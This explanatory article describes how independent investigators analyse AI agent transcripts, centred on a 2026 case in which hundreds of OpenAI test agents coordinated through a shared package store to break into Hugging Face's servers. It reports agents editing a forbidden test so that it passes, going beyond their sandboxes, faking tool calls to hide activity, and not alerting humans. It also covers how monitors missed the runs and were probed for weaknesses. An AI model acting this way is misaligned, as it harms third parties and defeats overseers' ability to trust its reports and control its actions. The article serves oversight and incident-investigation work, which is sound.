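# How outside investigators review very large records of AI agent behaviour

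## Agent logs, outside investigators and the July 2026 incident

Log analysis is the study of the records that AI systems leave behind when they answer people or operate software. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as turning unstructured records into structured data that researchers can use to answer a stated question. Often the question is whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because a tool did not work. The same records are the main evidence when an AI system does something that nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's computers. Such events are no longer rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, published a survey of 44 incidents in which systems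 from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some systems had escaped from their test environments, and others had made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

### What a transcript contains

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Software runs the model in a loop. The model produces text, and the software carries out any action specified in the text and returns the result to the model for the next step. A transcript is the record of one run, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The logs usually add times, token counts and error codes.

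Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a billing program that fails one of its tests, and forbids it to change the tests. The transcript opens with that instruction. The agent then reasons, "The test expects 12.50 and the program returns 12.05. Open the file and look at the rounding." Next, it makes a tool call, which is recorded as an action together with its output. The action is a command to display the billing file, and the output is the file's forty lines. The agent reasons again, "I can't find the fault. The instruction forbids editing the test, but a pass is what counts." The next tool call changes the expected number in the test from 12.50 to 12.05, and its output shows that every test now passes.

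A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. In the billing example, the tool calls show only that the agent edited a forbidden file, while the chain of thought shows whether it had lost track of the instruction or chose to ignore it. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites experiments showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. How far an investigator can rely on a chain of thought therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

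Models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at one time. When a long run exceeds it, the software around the agent has to drop or condense the older text, so the agent continues without the full text of what it did earlier. An investigator using a model to read the finished transcript faces the same limit and has to supply the text in pieces.

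Investigators use the term "scanner" for any automatic method of searching logs for a stated pattern. Some scanners are plain text rules; in the billing case, a rule could list every command that touches a test file. Others are language models that receive a passage and a written question, such as whether the agent knew it was breaking an instruction. An analysis agent is an AI agent that investigators set to search, label and summarise the records. It has more freedom than either kind of scanner because it chooses as it goes which transcripts to open and what to look for. It can therefore follow a chain of events from one transcript to the next, but it can also go wrong in more ways than a text rule can.

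### Who the investigators are and when they come in

Only a few organisations outside the AI companies do this work or build the methods for it. METR runs evaluations and incident investigations. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing they provide. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies what could happen if powerful AI systems purposefully acted against their developers' interests (*Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*). Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds software for examining transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff wrote much of the log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues, with researchers from METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several other institutions.

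Most of these groups began as testers, who control the conditions in a way that investigators do not. Before a model's release, testers choose the tasks, decide what the model may use, and can repeat a run that went wrong. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI explains that it switches off some safeguards for cybersecurity tests to find out the most a model can do, and then decides which protections the released product needs.

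Live monitoring takes place while the agent works. A scanner reads each new stretch of the transcript and alerts a person, or stops the run, if something looks wrong. Speed matters more than a full explanation, and the designers have to guess in advance what trouble will look like. Monitors also have to cover the runs where trouble occurs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in which the incident arose. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after using the incident to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how a monitor would have done without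 that knowledge.

Investigators who study an incident after the fact know how it ended, but because nobody planned it, they have to work with whatever records survive. They must find out which of perhaps thousands of runs mattered before they can explain any of them. Ezell and colleagues take their model from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from the error in the cockpit to the habits of the organisation. For AI agents, they propose three groups of causes. System factors come from the agent's training and design. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

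Testing a hypothesis about any of these requires records that the public seldom sees. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies contribute to today's incident databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer for access, on negotiated terms. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators not only read logs but also rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. METR expects an inquiry of that breadth to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

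### The July 2026 incident

The first large investigation of this narrower kind concerned a group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They published their findings on August 26, 2026, the same day that OpenAI published its own report. The account below comes mainly from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

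The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to obtain a secret string, the flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such tasks, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in that store, where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this message board and sent over a thousand messages.

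Agents had used similar boards during training since May, and only days earlier OpenAI had wiped one as a side effect of rebuilding the store. The new board grew much larger, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

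On July 10 one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on the open internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents gained access to the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join. About 700 eventually took part, including several coordinators who assigned the rest to separate lines of work. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

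Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face a day later.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the test solutions, as early reports, including The Decoder's, had said. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers without solving anything. They held back because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's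 version of the test had no such grader, but the agents spent days on schemes to satisfy one. These efforts led to the attack, in which they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, or anything else that would show how the scoring worked.

A count of motives supports this reading, with some reservations. Analysis agents labelled the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could give each transcript several labels. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, and a wish to help fellow agents in 21. They chose the scorer as the main motive in around 60 per cent and solutions or earlier runs in roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they think the two leading motives are often hard to tell apart.

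OpenAI, by contrast, names the attempt to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. But it also describes agents that kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag, when they had little use for a stolen answer, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The investigators' general conclusion therefore seems sound, although the split between 60 and 30 per cent is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

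The evidence is firmer on why the agents started looking for a way round the test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, a flaw that the test's makers did not plan. A separate count by OpenAI is consistent with this. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

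In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, the impossible tasks and the shared package store are contextual factors, and the false belief about the grader is a cognitive error. The investigators' remit did not cover the system factors, meaning how training had produced agents so ready to cheat and to persist. OpenAI investigated these itself and found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

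Few of the agents can have mistaken the attack for part of their assignment, since many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A handful declined to take part or limited what they did. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. However, the scans found little reasoning about how to deceive people, as opposed to deceiving automatic checks. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which makes the scarcity of such reasoning somewhat more informative, but they do not rule out that their scans missed stronger cases.

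The investigators had good reason to be cautious. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In six days, three people could read only selected passages and had to leave most of the searching to analysis agents.

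## What investigators are allowed to see, ask and publish

METR and Redwood Research examined the July incident at OpenAI's invitation, under terms that determined much of what they could find. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and started work that evening. The terms covered the questions they would answer, the dates they would study and OpenAI's rights over the text they would publish.

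### Seven questions and eighteen days

Wijk and colleagues list the seven agreed questions in their report. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
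6. Did different agents collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. METR had proposed close equivalents of the other six in a post on how to investigate a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. METR's *Updates* dates that post to July 28, the day before the agreement, so it is a good record of what the investigators would have liked.

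As The Decoder summarises the proposal, investigators should find out what the agents did and thought, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They should then trace the behaviour to its causes, such as particular runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address those causes. The July 29 agreement kept the questions about what the agents did and thought but dropped nearly all the others. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

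These exclusions left some questions only partly answered. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain why so many agents obeyed requests from strangers on the message board, but the investigators could not pursue it because training was an excluded topic.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to the shared package store on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Checking the June 26 claim was out of scope too.

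The end date, July 13, mattered more because the investigators saw no transcripts from the following week. In that week agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had administrator permissions on a cluster of its computers. The gap leaves some doubt even about the earlier records, because many agents had wanted to rewrite the logs of their own past actions. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any had done so by July 13, but they could not rule out that agents with more control over OpenAI's systems did so afterwards.

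### Access to data, models and staff

The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they asked for data, and OpenAI's staff decided what to collect and how. Their findings therefore depended on OpenAI's search method, because they would not learn of any agent it missed.

The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the internal research model behind the other 95 per cent. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out rerunning the main model, which METR had proposed. The loss is serious because rerunning the model would have let investigators change a single condition, such as telling the agents that no grader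 would read their transcripts, and see whether they still looked for a way round the test. Instead, the investigators had to infer causes from what the agents happened to write at the time.

Because training was excluded, the investigators also could not search the training data or run the ablation tests that the proposal suggested for a deeper inquiry. In these tests, researchers remove part of the training data to learn how it affects the model.

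OpenAI was generous in other respects, and handed over the transcripts with their chains of thought intact. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who gave their impressions of the agents and explained how colleagues had put the datasets together. Wijk and colleagues describe these researchers as forthcoming and say that OpenAI shared additional datasets on several occasions.

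### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact (remove before publication) anything that was not already public. It did so mostly to protect intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than a hundred quotations from chains of thought, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. It also removed figures on the length of the transcripts, some facts about how it had trained and used the research model, and part of a method for estimating how much agent activity was missing from the records.

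The investigators paraphrased passages they could not quote and marked every paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation of these passages, and the original text is often close to unintelligible. The investigators left out one passage because they were very unsure what the agent had meant, and a paraphrase would have looked more precise than their understanding.

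To limit the damage from redactions, METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of such reports. The investigators and the company first try to agree on wording that describes roughly what is missing at each point. METR then discloses in the statement whether the company removed anything important for which they could not agree on a description. In August, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its survey of incidents at four companies, opens with an almost identical statement.

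The device lets a reader who trusts METR assume that no important finding was removed without notice. But it covers only what the investigators knew and had to take out, not data that OpenAI never supplied or the subtler effects of negotiation. OpenAI commented on the drafts as well as redacting them, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They submitted six versions between August 1 and August 21. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

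### Three visits

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but the investigators worked there for six. Their account changed so much between visits that the extra time may have been the most valuable thing OpenAI gave them.

The investigators began on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a reconstructed set of roughly 150,000 message board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and then the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the final day, July 31. In the draft they submitted the next evening, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was and had barely had time to look at most of it.

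On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for a much broader collection of data. They were willing to go ahead without it if they could state plainly what was missing. OpenAI chose not to provide the broader collection because assembling it would have taken substantial extra time. It invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to work on the material they already had, which by then was about 285 transcripts.

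On this visit the investigators decoded many of the files that agents had shared, worked out approximate times for the agents' actions, and ran their first scans of every transcript in the set. Afterwards they better understood how agents had reasoned about ethical limits and how their coordination had developed, but they still could not tell how sophisticated that coordination was. Their tests suggested that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at about 30 per cent.

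How OpenAI selected those transcripts probably contributed to the gap. Its staff had searched for signs of the intrusion itself, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems or of the weaknesses the agents used. For the visit of August 15 and 16, they ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board's location. This returned 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300.

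Once the investigators could see nearly all the participants, they could identify who had written and who had read a given message, and so follow the large joint projects from beginning to end. They had mistaken the word "PHASEONE", which appears all over the board, for a stage in some collective project, but now learned that it was the name of an agent who was one of the most important organisers.

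The last visit also changed the investigators' answer to one of the seven questions, the one about concealment. They discovered that agents had learned to fake tool calls, so that a transcript showed one command or output when something else had happened. They eventually found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts. If the work had stopped after the two planned days, the published report would have contained no account of successful tampering and little about how the agents organised themselves. Ajeya Cotra told The Indian Express that the team grasped some of the biggest points only on its last day in the building.

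### Scope, time and independence

Criticism of these terms has come from people close to the investigation as well as from outsiders. Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators. He told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem.

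Shlegeris seems clearly right on those two matters. The August report cannot support any conclusion about how severe the whole episode was or whether OpenAI's fixes will work, because the agreement excluded both. The narrow scope weakens the findings on how the agents communicated and why they joined the attack on Hugging Face less, since the investigators eventually had most of the relevant transcripts for that week.

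Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, objects to intellectual property as a reason for the limits. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, although their makers also care about intellectual property. This is a fair answer to the claim that secrecy makes deep access impossible. But inspectors in those industries have legal authority, while METR had only an invitation, so the comparison is a better argument for legislation than for turning the invitation down.

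Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relations with companies. While drafting and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these concerns affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. They also argue that bringing in independent researchers early, while the company's own inquiry is still running, is valuable and should be encouraged. OpenAI likewise called the collaboration an important precedent.

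There is some evidence that the investigators kept their independence on important matters. They published a view of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's, listed the topics they could not cover, and reported how much activity their earlier datasets had missed. But readers cannot tell which judgement calls favoured the company. The investigators' admission makes the report more trustworthy as scholarship, but it also confirms the critics' point that investigators who depend on being invited back are under pressure even if nobody deliberately applies it.

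Some American legislators want to remove that pressure. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that companies should have to report such incidents and failures of containment. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, one of two bipartisan bills that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

### The agreements that followed

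METR's next incident investigation began on better terms. In September Anthropic engaged METR to examine four cases in which early or experimental versions of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

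The right to look outside the period matters here because Anthropic's own first search missed an incident. In July the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of sessions, and in August its staff searched them and found a fourth incident, from January. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* contrasts the broad access promised in this case with the partial access that METR had at OpenAI. METR's list of publications, which runs to November 5, includes no report on the four incidents. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that no report on the four incidents exists.

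Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research returned to OpenAI to examine a subject that the July agreement had excluded. One employee from each spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, which METR published in October.

Both companies have since moved towards embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for months and do not have to wait for an incident. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, whereas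 in August OpenAI could remove anything that was not public.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is allowed to describe the kind of material Anthropic has removed and say whether it considers the removal justified. METR is the only organisation with these terms so far. Evaluators one level down receive less information but can still publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

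Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to his company as well. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 offer less. They cover four organisations, each with a separate subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will investigate whether models could work covertly against their developers.

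Apollo has published its terms in some detail. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold evidence to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

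The most unusual rule covers conversations with employees. According to terms quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo can still use an employee's warning as a lead when looking for problems.

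Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the work itself, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

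### When the evidence is the secret

Investigators may see much more evidence than they can publish. On November 5 METR published a review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It spent about eleven weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

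METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's redactions removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would check first to test that conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that a precise account of what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and might also show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

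That argument is stronger for a review of research speed than for an incident investigation. The evidence in the review was largely trade secrets. After an incident, most of the evidence concerns what the agents did, and a company can usually publish that without showing others how to build a better model. Evidence and trade secrets do overlap when investigators ask how training produced the behaviour, a question that the July agreement ruled out. McCandlish also noted that the review began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it did not test the narrower redaction rights that Anthropic accepted in October.

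### What outsiders find on their own

Some facts become public without any agreement with the developer, because agents that act on the open internet leave traces on other people's computers, which the developer cannot redact. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which the company had chosen not to disclose. Researchers later counted at least ten undisclosed sites that the agents had used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

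The victims of an attack have the best records of this kind. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days from its own evidence, The Decoder reports. Such records can show what an intruder did and when, but they contain none of its reasoning, so they could not have shown whether the agents were after the scorer or the solutions. Investigators can still use outside records to check what a developer hands over. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on July 13, and the transcripts OpenAI supplied show them losing access at the same time.

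## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

Before investigators interpret a set of transcripts, they need to know how much of the activity it contains and whether anyone could have changed it, because even a perfect reading of incomplete or altered records can mislead them. Hugging Face, for example, had to reconstruct the attack by OpenAI's agents without the agents' reasoning. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Its account of the technical steps closely matches OpenAI's, but it attributes the work of about 700 agents to a single agent that wanted to steal the test solutions.

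Findings that something never happened depend most heavily on having complete records. Wijk and colleagues report that no agent alerted a human. Suppose one agent had done so, but the investigators had never received more than the 285 transcripts from their second visit. If those had been a random 30 per cent of the total, there would have been a 70 per cent chance that this agent's transcript was missing, and reading the other transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

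### Message tracing

The investigators could test for missing transcripts because they had two records of the same events. The transcripts recorded what each agent did, and the package store kept the messages that agents had left there. If a transcript was missing, the messages its agent had sent were still on the board. Message tracing uses those messages to test the transcripts:

1. Draw messages at random from the board, leaving out files. Agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so a few large files would otherwise dominate the sample.
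2. For each message, search every transcript for the tool call that wrote it. Finding the words is not enough, because they also appear in the transcripts of agents that read the message.
3. If the exact call does not turn up, use the sender's name and the content to look for the agent that probably wrote it.
4. Divide the number of messages traced by the number drawn. The result estimates how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

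An analysis agent was instructed to search exhaustively and to try other methods if the first one failed. When it could not trace a message, either the transcript was missing or the search had overlooked it. The share of messages traced is therefore roughly the share of messages that the transcripts cover multiplied by the search's success rate, so it tends to understate how complete the transcripts are.

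In their first test, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They found the writers of only three of the 15 among the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more closely and found the writers of six, so the first search missed at least half of those it could have found. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those 300.

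The investigators repeated the test on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, this time counting messages on any subject. They traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent but not to a particular action.

Samples of this size need a margin of error. Wijk and colleagues published the counts without one, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent interval can be calculated from them. If investigators trace *k* messages out of *n*, the lower limit is the true share that would give them a 2.5 per cent chance of tracing *k* or more, and the upper limit is the share that would give them the same chance of tracing *k* or fewer. For 99 out of 100, the upper limit *p* solves 1 − *p*¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 99.97 per cent.

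| Transcripts searched | Messages in the sample | Traced | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285, first search | 15 about the attack | 3 to their writer | 20% | 4.3–48.1% |
| 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 to their writer | 40% | 16.3–67.7% |
| 285, OpenAI's larger test | About 300 about the attack | About 75 to their writer | 25% | 20.2–30.3% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 to the exact action | 93% | 86.1–97.1% |
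| About 1,300 | The same 100 | 99 to an agent | 99% | 94.6–99.97% |

Three out of 15 was enough to justify asking for more data, but the transcripts could still have held anywhere from a twentieth of the attack to nearly half. OpenAI's closer search added to the uncertainty, because six out of 15 is compatible with transcripts that held two thirds of the attack. The larger test narrowed the share to between a fifth and just under a third. OpenAI's own estimate of about 30 per cent allows for some messages that its search had missed.

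Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents they could study were responsible for "well over 95 per cent" of the relevant messages in the final set. This is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the best estimate is 99 per cent but the lower limit is just under 95, and the estimate includes six matches that rest on names and context. The difference from the earlier set is still far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

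The test measures the share of messages, not of agents, because a random message is more likely to come from an agent that wrote a lot. The board held about 63,000 messages, excluding files, so if the missing 1 per cent had all come from agents that posted once each, more than 600 agents would be missing. Nothing suggests that such a group existed, but message tracing alone could not rule it out.

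It also depends on the board being a good record. Agents also communicated through a board in another part of the package store, which was active about five hours before the main one, and some passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication through the package store was in the part that the investigators received. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

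Investigators also cannot sample a message that an agent had already deleted. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran it. One way to check for deletions is to look in the copy for messages that the transcripts show agents sending. Wijk and colleagues scanned the transcripts for agents trying to edit or delete messages, and found attempts but none that succeeded. They think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

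### How the transcripts were chosen

OpenAI found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a sensible way to learn how the attack worked, but a bad way to learn how the agents as a group behaved, because nearly every agent in transcripts that mention the attack will appear to have joined it. Agents that declined, or that spent their time on other projects, are more likely to be absent. One of the agents missing from the early set had introduced signed messages, which let agents prove who had written an instruction.

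OpenAI gave the investigators a partial list of the signs it had searched for. The list included the location of the message board, which later proved enough by itself to find nearly all the participants, so something else must have narrowed the first set. Perhaps the staff required several signs to appear together, or searched only some of the runs. Without the full rule, an outsider cannot tell which, so they cannot judge what kinds of agents the set left out.

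For the final search, OpenAI took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with access to the logs could repeat it. It leaves out agents that used only other channels, and anything that happened in other tests or after July 13. It does include agents that read the board without writing to it, which makes a large group of missing participants less likely.

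The simple rule missed roughly a hundred of the earlier 285 transcripts, but the investigators kept them in the final set. That set contains few agents that never used the board, so it can show how agents behaved once they had found one another, but not how they differed from the tens of thousands that never did.

### Missing agents and missing activity

The gap between 99 and 93 per cent in the final test reflects the difference between two kinds of incompleteness. In one, an agent's whole transcript is missing, and investigators can ask the developer for more data. In the other, they have the transcript but it omits part of the agent's activity, and more transcripts will not supply what is missing.

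Some of the six messages that Wijk and colleagues could trace only to an agent were posted after its transcript ended. One appeared 30 minutes after the end, one after two hours and a third after about three and a half hours. A background program that the agent had started posted the third message automatically. The agent's sandbox must still have been running then, which suggests that the end of the transcript is missing, although the agent may have stopped earlier.

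Other gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's sandbox to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but left its messages on the board. Two untraced messages, both from the same agent, fell into such a gap. In its chain of thought, the agent noticed messages in its own name that it did not remember sending, which confirms the explanation.

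The investigators also estimated these losses without using messages. They worked out how long some of the resets had lasted, assumed the others were similar, and calculated that agents had lost 7.5 per cent of their running time after finding the board. They consider this too high and prefer 3 to 4 per cent, but readers cannot check the correction because OpenAI removed the reasons for it from the published report. The correction makes little practical difference, because the interval for 93 out of 100 allows for about 3 to 14 per cent of messages to lack a recorded action, a range that includes both estimates. The investigators' overall estimate that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board fits the evidence.

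The missing passages may contain more than their share of the behaviour that the investigators were looking for, whereas a random loss of this size would matter little. Agents submit their answers at the end of a transcript, so that is where they would use any cheat they had prepared. Wijk and colleagues saw agents do this less than they expected, and name the missing endings as one likely reason. They also found weak evidence that some resets followed agents' experiments with breaking out of their sandboxes.

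### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, investigators can put one agent's actions in order but cannot reliably tell whether it acted before or after another agent, so they would struggle to say which agent invented a technique and which copied it.

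The investigators filled in the times themselves. They looked for tool calls whose output happened to show the real time, for example because the agent had asked its computer for the date or had received a fresh web page with a time attached. A program extracted these readings and rejected any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. The investigators then estimated the times in between by linear interpolation, which assumes that every step took equally long. If step *a* happened at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*ᵦ, the estimated time of a step *k* between them is

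*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose an agent's step 100 finished at 14:00 and step 160 at 14:30. Step 120 is a third of the way along, so its estimated finish time is 14:10. But if step 110 was a program that ran for 20 minutes, the other 59 steps took only about ten seconds each, and step 120 finished at about 14:23. The error is largest where the recorded times are far apart and one action took unusually long.

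To measure the errors, the investigators hid one known reading at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

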